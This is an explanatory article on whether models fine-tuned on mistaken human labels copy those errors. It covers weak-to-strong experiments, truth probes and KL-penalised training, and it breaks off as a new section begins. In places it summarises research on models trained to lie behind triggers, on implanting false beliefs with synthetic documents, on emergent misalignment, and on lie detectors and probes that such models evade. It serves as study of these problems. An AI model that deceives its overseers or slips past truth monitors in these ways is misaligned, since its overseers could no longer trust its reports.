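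Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. This surprised the experimenters, because a larger model has more capacity to fit the mistakes and the training rewarded it for doing so. They suggested that it may be hard for one pretrained model to fit another's errors from limited data. Earlier researchers had seen something similar when training one network to reproduce another's predictions.

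Part of the trend may come from students' own mistakes rather than copying. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when the student and supervisor are both wrong, they agree even if the student didn't copy. Larger models make fewer mistakes of their own, and this alone would reduce the agreement. The fall in accuracy during training is better evidence of copying, because those students were more accurate before they saw more of the labels.

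### Letting the student disagree

Some of the copying is avoidable. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when these contradict the supervisor's. For a yes/no question, let *f* be the student's probability of "yes" and *w* the supervisor's. Let *r* be the student's answer rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". With CE for cross-entropy, the *confidence loss* is:

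*L* = (1 − α) CE(*f*, *w*) + α CE(*f*, *r*)

This is the same as training the student towards a single target, (1 − α)*w* + α*r*. The weight α starts at zero, so the student first learns what the task is from the supervisor. It rises to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others over the first fifth of training. The rounding threshold moves so that half the examples in each batch count as "yes", which matches the balanced datasets in the experiment.

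Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.9 that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, while the student gives 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5 and α at 0.75, the student's target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or 0.225. Training pushes the student further towards "no", the true answer. But if the student had started at 0.6, its target would be 0.975, above the supervisor's 0.9. The loss strengthens whichever answer the student already rates as more likely, so it helps only if the student tends to be right when it disagrees with the supervisor.

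In these experiments, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on text datasets from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which means that the student matched the correct answers more often than the labels it had learned from.

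The confidence loss also reduced the benefit of stopping early. For students much larger than their supervisors, choosing the stopping point with correct labels instead of the supervisor's labels added about 15 points of PGR under ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 5 with the confidence loss. The method was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for small students, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm. Its moving threshold also requires an estimate of how common each answer is, which is practical when there are only a few possible answers but not for a chatbot that writes free text.

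### Errors that are easy to predict

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can affect a student very differently. Burns and colleagues showed this first with simple linear classifiers that answered science questions using lists of numbers taken from inside a language model. The supervisor used only the first part of each list and the student used a longer part, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. The student improved little on the supervisor, and the two agreed far more often than the supervisor was right.

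The experimenters then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels, flipping some at random until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. This time the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also combined the two kinds of error by taking a supervisor that saw 300 numbers and flipping some of its labels at random. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor was before the flips. It had removed the random errors but kept the predictable ones, as we would expect from the loss.

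They also fine-tuned language models on sets of labels that had the same number of errors but on different questions. When the errors fell on the longest questions, the models learned to copy them much faster than they learned to copy a weak model's natural mistakes. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

In the most extreme test, the experimenters made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. They then asked the student for its own view. With ordinary fine-tuning, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although a few tasks still showed a real gain.

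The students in the main experiments had never learned to imitate small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting people. Burns and colleagues therefore warned that their results may be too optimistic about human supervision, and that their experiments only partly capture the human simulator problem.

### Which errors a student inherits

A theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, links a student's improvement to its failure to fit the labels. They call this failure the *misfit*, and measure it as the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's. With error also measured as an average squared difference, from the truth, they proved that:

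student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof treats each possible set of answers as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their answers. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor's labels. The proof assumes that the truth is also reachable, and that so is every point on a straight line between two reachable points. The lines from the student's point to the labels and to the truth must then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to the labels by moving towards the truth. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. Rearranging this gives the inequality.

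If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, for example, the student's error is at most 1. If the student can reproduce the labels exactly, the misfit is zero and the student has the same error as the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues found that the improvement closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic and real data. Their condition about straight lines holds when training adjusts only a network's last linear layer, but it may not hold when training adjusts the whole network. They also proved a looser version for students that can only come close to the truth and that learn from a limited number of labels.

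Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors survive. Their student is linear, so it can represent some patterns in the data and not others. They divide the supervisor's error in the same way. In the simplest case, the student copies all of the error that it can represent and filters out the rest:

student's error = *A* + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

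Here *A* is the error the student would have even with correct labels, because it cannot represent the whole truth. In an example with two dimensions, the student can represent one and not the other. The supervisor has an average squared error of 4 in one dimension and 1 in the other, and *A* is 2. The outcome depends on which dimension contains the larger error:

| | The student cannot represent the larger error | The student can represent the larger error |
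|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Error that the student copies | 1 | 4 |
| Student's error with correct labels (*A*) | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with the supervisor's labels | 3 | 6 |

The two supervisors are equally accurate, but one produces a student better than itself and the other produces a student worse than itself. Li and Cai also show that a developer cannot always find out which case applies by collecting more unlabelled data. They construct two situations in which the truth differs but each supervisor and student gives the same answers in both. Training on the same supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. To know which situation they are in, the developer needs some correct labels or other knowledge about the truth.

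These results are exact for squared error and linear learners, and the accompanying experiments use synthetic data. If something similar holds when developers fine-tune language models, human labels could lead to more copying than equally accurate labels from a small model. A small model's mistakes may not correspond to anything simple in a larger model, which would then filter many of them out. But the claim about the Great Wall probably appears many times in the internet text a model is trained on, and the model can represent both what people believe about it and what is true. It would then copy this error almost in full, while filtering out the labellers' individual slips.

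This inference may seem to conflict with the finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes, since a larger model should be able to represent more of them. Training time may explain the finding. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the advantages that earlier theories give the student: more capacity than the supervisor, stronger regularisation, or stopping before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case with plentiful data, in which a small neural network corrects its supervisor's labels early in training and can become worse again if training continues. A large student might thus be able to represent a small model's mistakes but not train long enough to learn them. It would need much less training to learn a misconception that it already knew from pretraining.

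### Misleading shortcuts and rewritten labels

Many systematic errors come from a shortcut that usually works. Cows mostly appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier that relies on the background will get most pictures right but mislabel a cow in a desert. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when a supervisor with such a weakness labels data for a stronger student. They compared the share of unusual cases in the supervisor's training data with the share in the data it labelled.

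If unusual cases make up the same share of the supervisor's and the student's training data, the theory predicts that a student with enough labels will improve on its supervisor. If the shares differ, the improvement shrinks roughly with the square of the difference. It can disappear even with unlimited labels, for example when unusual cases make up 40% of the supervisor's data but only 10% of the student's. Experiments on four image datasets followed this pattern on average. When the supervisor had learned from heavily skewed data, students improved most when their own data was equally skewed, and less as the experimenters added unusual cases to balance it.

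By analogy, labellers who judge claims by a rule of thumb may be reliable on everyday questions but not on a dataset with many exceptions to that rule. Developers often choose difficult questions to teach a model more. If the rule fails on these questions, a strong student may lose some of the advantage it would have had on ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so it is not known whether this happens with human labellers.

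A strong model could also rewrite the labels before it learns from them. In *label refinement*, developers show the model some weakly labelled examples and ask it to write new answers, hoping it will learn the task without copying the mistakes. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved that, under their assumptions, both label refinement and training directly on the weak labels leave an error that no amount of data removes.

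Somerstep and colleagues treat a pretrained model as a mixture of different ways of answering, which they call concepts. The developers want to change the proportions in which the model uses these concepts. When the model sees labelled examples, it infers which concept probably produced them and answers accordingly. But the examples contain mistakes, so the model gives some weight to the wrong concepts, and its new labels differ slightly from those of a model that had learned from correct examples. They describe a statistical procedure that would recover the right proportions, but say it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

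This argument extends to human misconceptions if one concept is "give the true answer" and another is "give the answer most people would give". Labels that are right on easy questions and wrong about the Great Wall fit the second concept better. A strong model that saw enough of them might rewrite the rest of the dataset to match popular belief, even on questions the labellers happened to get right.

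### Human falsehoods in pretraining text

Models learn human misconceptions even before fine-tuning. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family. The researchers suggested that the larger models were better at imitating the falsehoods in their training text.

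The effect of size did not last. In 2022 DeepMind reported that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 29.5% for its predecessor Gopher. Neither model was trained on human feedback, so the improvement came from better modelling of text. In the same year, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The questions have been public for five years, so a current model may have been trained on the answers. TruthfulQA is still evidence that a model can repeat popular falsehoods from its training text, but it no longer supports the view that more capable models do so more often.

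### Tests with human labellers

Experiments on what mistaken human labels do to a capable model are harder to find. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, write that fine-tuning on erroneous human supervision can make a model worse than it was before. They cite *Critique Fine-Tuning* by Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), but that study compares training a model to imitate answers with training it to criticise them, and does not isolate the effect of beliefs that labellers share.

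Other experiments do show that wrong labels can damage a capable model. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Jian Ouyang, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about coding, finance, health and law. Performance in these subjects fell sharply when only 10% to 25% of the answers were incorrect. The models consistently performed well again only when at least half of the data was correct, and they rarely became as robust and safe as the original model. The incorrect answers were either obviously or subtly wrong, but that distinction doesn't show whether people commonly believe them.

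This damage is compatible with weak-to-strong generalization, because a student can be more accurate than its supervisor and still be less accurate than it was before fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues saw this in chess, where some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. For a developer who wants a truthful reference model, the comparison with the original model matters more than the comparison with the labellers, because a model that beats its labellers may still have lost correct answers that it would have given before fine-tuning.

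Experiments suggest that models can learn to predict people's judgements from their answers. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) describes models that had to decide whether to make an exception to a rule in cases such as shopping or customer service. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's rates of refusing to make an exception differed from people's by 42.6 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on people's yes/no answers reduced the difference to 29.3 points, and including their explanations reduced it to 15.9. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference fell from 37.4 points to 16.2 with yes/no answers alone and to 21.9 with explanations included.

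For these decisions, the aim was to match human judgement, and there was no separate fact for people to get wrong. The result is therefore evidence that human labels can teach a model to predict human choices, but not that the model will copy people's factual errors. If explanations also help a model learn the reasoning behind a misconception, asking labellers to explain their answers could make their mistakes easier to copy. These experiments did not test this.

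The closest test used human workers who had too little time to do the task well. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, first repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with written answers instead of classifications. Small models solved maths problems, wrote database queries and responded to instructions, and larger models learned from their answers. The larger models did better than the small ones on every task, but much worse than when they learned from correct answers.

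Ye and colleagues then tried to improve the larger models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between answers and applies a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. When the comparisons also came from a small model, DPO gave little or no improvement. A weak penalty let the larger model exploit mistakes in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model too close to its starting point to correct the errors it had learned from the written answers.

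In the human part of the study, workers wrote and compared answers to everyday instructions under a time limit, and a model with 70 billion parameters was trained on the results. DPO again did less well than a method that replaced some of the workers' answers with the model's own. So a model can correct some errors in human data, at least when they result from haste. People in a hurry may leave out a step or misread a request, and a capable model can often write something better. More time would not correct a misconception that the workers share, and when they compared two answers, they would tend to choose the one that agreed with it. To measure how often models copy such beliefs, an experiment would need labellers who answer carefully and are still wrong, and a separate test of whether the model gave the right answer before it was trained on their labels.

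## What a model still represents after training on answers it disbelieves

When a fine-tuned model repeats a labeller's mistake, it may no longer represent the true answer internally, or it may still represent it but not output it. Outputs alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers look inside the model, usually by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that estimates whether a statement is true from the model's *activations* (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). Experiments since 2023 suggest that models often still represent the truth after training on false answers. How much of it they retain depends on how the training presents the falsehood, and some probes measure something other than truth.

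### Models with an unreliable character

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In one dataset, Bob accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. In another, he treats a region's largest city as its capital. The researchers made 96 of these "quirky" models from eight language models and 12 datasets.

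Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one. A value of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. It still recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

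Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer regardless of the model's output, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the output instead. This may mean that the model works out the facts first and then adapts its reply to the character. However, the same fine-tuning also taught these models the correct answers for Alice, so they had to keep the truth available. A reference model that learns only from labellers has no equivalent of Alice, so its training rewards the truth only where labellers give it.

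Later experiments used similar triggers. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes models from the benchmark Liars' Bench that answer true-or-false questions wrongly only when the prompt begins with a trigger, such as a male first name or a formal greeting. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that lie detectors did little better than chance in many of that benchmark's settings. They note that a model fine-tuned to call the sky green may still represent it as blue, may now represent it as green, or may have learned a reflex that involves neither representation. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

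Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models that reveal a belief in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model assumes that the user is a woman and chooses French word endings to match, then denies knowing the user's gender. Detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models that were only prompted to lie. On the trained models, it fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the experimenters had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

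These results are less discouraging than they seem for reading the truth out of a model. The detectors tested for signs of lying, whereas Mallen and colleagues' probes tested for the correct answer. A model that predicts human belief isn't necessarily lying, so a lie detector could fail to flag it even if the model still represents the truth.

### Training on graded falsehoods

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what a model still represents after training on false labels. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on false answers to questions on arithmetic word problems, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They generated the answers by instructing a model to be wrong, then having it rewrite each answer three times, making it worse each time. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers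 sorted the answers into five levels. In one trivia example, the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid at the lowest level, in London at the middle one and floating in the Gulf of Mexico at the highest. They deleted the instructions before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only questions and answers.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then tested each fine-tuned model on new questions in three ways. When it answered freely, its answers were about as wrong as those in its training data. But when it had to choose between the true answer and one false answer from each level, it still gave the true one a higher probability. A truth probe gave a mixed result, and became worse at distinguishing answers like those used in training from true ones as the training answers became more wrong.

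The models could still pick out the truth in at least one format, multiple choice. That result may overstate how much the truth still guided them, because the training changed how they wrote answers but never had them choose a letter. The shift in the probe suggests that training changed the models' knowledge as well as their wording, but the false answers did not completely replace the true ones.

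Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on harmful data in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Training on false but harmless answers had the same effect here. With the arithmetic data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level of wrongness to over 60% at the highest, with little loss of general ability. In all four domains, the lower the probability the original model assigned to the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became.

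Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from the conflict between what a model states and what it still represents as true. These first experiments can't establish that, because the answers the model disbelieved most were also the most absurd, and training on absurd answers might do damage for other reasons.

### One false fact, presented in two ways

Their second set of experiments kept the false claim the same and varied its presentation. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union, and built two false datasets for each:

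- For the *instructed-false* version, they told a model to answer questions about the topic incorrectly, on the basis of a false claim such as "Remain won", and never to admit that the claim was false.
- For the *immersive-false* version, they described a world in which the claim was true, including what had followed from it, and told the model that it knew this to be so.

They again removed the instructions, so the two versions could affect the fine-tuned model only through the answers. They measured how much belief in the true fact survived by subtracting the average probe score for statements of the false claim from the average for statements of the fact. After instructed-false training, models that kept more of this belief were more misaligned, with a correlation across facts of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

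Immersive-false training usually pushed the surviving belief below zero, meaning the probe rated the false claim as truer than the fact. It also caused less misalignment for all 12 facts on the first set of questions and for 11 on the second. Checking whether a model repeats a claim therefore reveals little about whether the model has accepted it. Inspecting the data would not have helped much either, since two content filters flagged at most about 2% of any false dataset and neither could be used to predict which version would do more harm.

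Applying these experiments to human labels is an inference, because a model produced all the false answers on purpose. A labeller who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon writes without any instruction to mislead and may add supporting details that also seem true to them, which is closer to the immersive version. If the comparison holds, sincere mistakes should cause less misalignment than deliberate ones but displace more of the model's belief in the truth. However, every answer in the wrongness experiments was wrong, while most human labels are right, and a few scattered mistakes may change the model's representations very little. The experiments also covered only the Qwen and Gemma model families and one method of fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added parameters.

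### When a falsehood replaces the truth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models accept false claims as deeply as possible. They generated news articles, textbooks and other documents that treated a claim as true, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of them mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They tested whether the model used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and whether it held to the claim when another model argued against it.

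Most of the claims passed these tests. Ordinary truth probes also classified them as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A model trained on the gravity claim used the false law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text stating it.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. On a smaller model, the probes caught most of the falsehoods but could not distinguish the most plausible ones, invented versions of recent events, from real knowledge. Where the probes succeeded, they may have detected a trace of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

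So a model doesn't always keep representing the truth after it is trained on false claims. Short labelled answers probably implant a claim less deeply than thousands of documents do, since Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a key reason the beliefs spread to related tasks. Popular misconceptions are hard to place on their scale because they seem plausible to people, but a model may have read many corrections of them.

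### Answering in character

Training a model to predict its labellers resembles training it to play the part of a typical labeller. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) examined how far playing a part changes what a model represents as true in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They fine-tuned models on 300 questions and answers in the voice of a historical character, such as Darwin. They then tested the models on claims that people of the period believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible "aether".

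The experimenters scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on a character raised the score of the outdated claims by only 0.05. When they had the model state such a claim and then asked whether it was sure, it defended the claim 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims that the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character. A more intensive method, which trains a model on a written description of a character's outlook and on reflections in that character's voice, raised the score by 0.12 and the share of claims defended to 62%.

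For labelled data, this suggests that a model can learn to answer as someone else would while its own representation of the facts changes little. But there are two reasons to expect a weaker separation in a reference model. First, Sturgeon and colleagues kept a prompt naming the character during their tests, which indicates to the model that it is playing a part, whereas ordinary fine-tuning data contains no such prompt. Second, in the text that models learn from, the beliefs of past centuries are clearly marked as outdated, while misconceptions that are still common appear as both fact and error.

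Emergent misalignment shifted the probe scores more than playing a character did. In Llama models that had learned from harmful data, scores for false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on the same scale. In *Knowingly Wrong*, by contrast, the most misaligned models kept the strongest belief in the truth. Both findings can be correct because the studies tested different kinds of claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in the fact that the training contradicted, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured morally charged claims outside the training topic and found that scores for neutral facts barely moved.

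### What a probe measures

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can go wrong in the same way a reporter can. On Alice's prompts, for instance, the model gives the correct answer, so a probe trained on them might learn to detect either the correct answer or the model's output.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model sees a secret value, 0 or 1, and earns reward for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, as one would expect if it had learned to detect the answer that the game called for. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

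The second probe had about twice as many examples. The secret value also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it rather than a conclusion the model had reached. Information that a probe can read may also have no effect on the model's answer. When Jayabahu shifted the activations in the direction this probe associated with the truth, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful.

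Instructions can also cause probes to misclassify answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) told models to play characters such as a flat-earther and placed either a true or a false answer after the same instruction. One published probe's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below chance. Several probes had learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, because the true answers in their training data usually did. A new probe, trained on data that included questions with an instruction to answer falsely, scored 0.976 in the same test. Von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confusions of this kind remain to be found.

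A probe meant to find truth in a reference model is most likely to find popular belief instead. If the probe is trained on facts that everybody knows, such as the locations of large cities, we can't tell which of the two it has learned, so its training data needs examples in which most people are wrong. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that even a good probe may detect the model's own judgement instead of the truth. This isn't a drawback here, because a direct translator also passes on the model's mistakes.

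### A test for a given reference model

A developer could combine these methods to find out whether a particular reference model predicts human belief or reports the truth. The test needs questions with known answers, and a fresh sample of labellers to show what people believe about each. The most useful questions are ones that most labellers get wrong and that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. If the model hadn't answered correctly before, a false answer might only reflect ignorance. The correct answer should be "yes" about as often as "no", so that a tendency to answer "yes" isn't mistaken for a belief.

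Some questions should cover topics absent from the fine-tuning data. A model that repeats popular errors only on questions from its training data may have memorised those answers. If it also starts making the usual human mistakes on new topics, it has probably learned something more general about what people believe.

The developer then measures how often the model agrees with the truth and how often with the labellers. If the test has 200 yes/no questions that most labellers get wrong, and the model gives the popular answer to 150 of them, it agrees with the majority 75% of the time and with the truth 25% of the time. The developer can also check the model's probabilities. If the model predicts labellers well, the probability it gives each answer will match the share of labellers who chose that answer. A model that merely shared their misconceptions wouldn't necessarily match those shares.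 A rough match is weak evidence, though, because common misconceptions also appear more often in pretraining text. If fine-tuning taught the model to predict labellers, it should match them more closely than the original model did.

Next, the developer changes who is supposedly answering. The prompt might introduce the answers as those of survey respondents, then as those of a panel of astronomers. If the model switches from the popular answer to the true one, this shows that it can produce the truth and that its default answers follow somebody else's view. If it doesn't switch, the result is harder to interpret, because its training may never have connected such descriptions to its answers. In the arithmetic experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, models trained with descriptions of the evaluator wrongly agreed with a user's sum 22% of the time when the prompt described a strict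 evaluator. Models trained without such descriptions did so 48% of the time, and changing the description made little difference.

Finally, the developer compares the answers with internal readings. One probe should come from the original model and stay fixed, and another should learn from the fine-tuned model's activations. They can disagree sharply. For one prompt in Jayabahu's experiments, a fixed probe scored 0.986 and a retrained one 0.080 on the same conversations, although both were perfect on conversations with allies. Indirect questions, such as the Great Wall calculation, provide a separate check. The main combinations would suggest the following:

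| Default answer | Answer as an expert | Probes and indirect questions | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | The model reports what it represents, at least on these questions |
| Popular error | True | True | It predicts labellers' beliefs and still has the truth |
| Popular error | Popular error | True | It still has the truth, but the prompt does not bring it out |
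| Popular error | True | Popular error | Unclear: the probes may follow the default answer, or the truth may be available only in an expert's role |
| Popular error | Popular error | Popular error | Fine-tuning has displaced the truth, if the original model had it |

Even if a reference model still represents the truth internally, that does not make it a truthful anchor. The KL penalty compares output probabilities, so it does not reward a policy for agreeing with something that only a probe can detect. The second row is still more encouraging than the last, because a different prompt might be enough to make the same model a more truthful reference.

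The test can't cover questions whose answers nobody knows, because people have to supply the answer key. A model that predicts what the best-informed people would say passes every item, like the SmartVault reporter that checked for every camera flaw people could think of. Asking the model for an expert's answer doesn't help, since it may give only what experts believe. Probes have the same limit. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts, and leaves open how they would perform on systems more intelligent than people. Even when a method searches for truth without labels, researchers still need known answers to check that it has found it.

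Developers can approximate questions beyond human knowledge with ones that only a few specialists can answer, or with forecasts that later events will settle. In the quirky models, probes trained on easy questions also worked on much harder ones, but the experimenters knew the answers to those too. The result makes it more plausible that a method also works beyond human knowledge, but doesn't give developers a way to check.

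## What a KL penalty toward a human-belief predictor does to a stronger policy

Suppose tests show that a reference model predicts what labellers believe, and the developer still uses it to anchor a stronger policy. Where the labellers are right, the KL penalty for giving the true answer is close to zero. Where they are wrong, the penalty is large, and training favours the true answer only if it earns enough extra reward to offset the penalty. A short formula gives the exact amount of extra reward needed.

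### The best policy under the penalty

For a given question, let *q(y)* be the probability that the reference model gives to the answer *y*, and *π(y)* the probability that the policy gives to it. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is:

KL(*π* ‖ *q*) = Σ *π(y)* log [*π(y)* / *q(y)*]

The KL penalty uses the natural logarithm. It is averaged over the policy's own answers, so an answer that the reference favours but the policy never gives adds nothing to the penalty.

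If *r(y)* is the reward for the answer *y*, training tries to maximise the expected reward minus β (beta) times the divergence:

*J(π)* = Σ *π(y)* *r(y)* − β KL(*π* ‖ *q*)

Here β is the price of one nat, measured in reward. The policy that maximises *J* takes each of the reference's probabilities and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward:

*π\*(y)* = *q(y)* exp(*r(y)*/β) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of *q(y)* exp(*r(y)*/β) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this result using only the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log *q(y)* = log *π\*(y)* − *r(y)*/β + log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective leaves:

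*J(π)* = β log *Z* − β KL(*π* ‖ *π\**)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when *π* equals *π\** and negative otherwise, so *π\** is the only optimal policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1.

The result is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it for control problems in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, relies on it.

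For any two answers *a* and *b*, *Z* cancels and the formula becomes a statement about log odds:

log [*π\*(a)* / *π\*(b)*] = log [*q(a)* / *q(b)*] + [*r(a)* − *r(b)*] / β

Ideal training thus ends with a policy whose odds are the reference's odds, shifted by the difference in reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that practical algorithms approximate this result when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

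### What the truth has to earn

In the Great Wall example, the reference assigns probability 0.90 to "yes", which is false, and 0.05 each to "no" and "not sure". The log odds of "no" against "yes" are log(0.05/0.90), or −2.89. The stronger policy will therefore give "no" a higher probability than "yes" only if the reward for "no" is more than 2.89β higher.

Suppose a perfect judge gives a reward of 1 for the truth and 0 for anything else. The best policy then depends on β:

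| β | "No" (true) | "Yes" (false) | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 82.9% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 28.0% | 68.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.25 | 74.2% | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

At a β of 0.5, the policy repeats the misconception more than two-thirds of the time, even though it can give the correct answer and the judge always rewards that answer. At a β of 0.1, the reference has little effect, so a light penalty does little harm to a short answer when the judge scores the true answer clearly higher.

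The reference has the most influence when the judge scores the answers almost equally. If β is 0.1 and the judge scores the truth only 0.1 higher than the alternatives, the policy gives the true answer 12.5% of the time. If all answers get the same score, the exponential factors cancel and the policy's probabilities equal the reference's, so it gives the false answer 90% of the time at any positive β, regardless of its knowledge.

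A judge that rewards true and false answers equally can even make a truthful policy less truthful. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a case where an automatic checker accepts both a correct and an incorrect answer. They add a penalty that pulls the ratio of the two answers' probabilities back to the reference's. If the policy initially favours the correct answer more strongly than the reference does, training reduces its accuracy. Their penalty is related but not identical to the KL penalty. The KL penalty has the same result when the rewards are equal, because the best policy is then a copy of the reference.

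Moya and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty limits how much a policy changes but doesn't ensure that the change is an improvement. They use Pinsker's inequality, by which the policy's probability for any set of answers can differ from the reference's by at most the square root of half the divergence. If the reference is rarely wrong, this bound caps the policy's errors. In the Great Wall example, it forces the policy to keep making the reference's error. A policy within 0.08 nats of the reference can lower the false answer's probability by at most 0.2, so it must give that answer at least 70% of the time.

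One remedy is to widen the reward gap between truth and falsehood. *TruthRL* (2025) describes training for truthfulness with a KL penalty and a three-way reward that distinguishes declining to answer from answering wrongly. If the truth earns 1, "not sure" earns 0 and a falsehood earns −1, then at a β of 0.5 the policy would tell the truth about the Great Wall 68% of the time instead of 28%, and repeat the misconception 23% of the time. The reward gap is now 2 instead of 1, which at this β gives the truth a 4-nat advantage, more than the 2.89 nats needed to make it likelier than the misconception.

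### The cost over many questions

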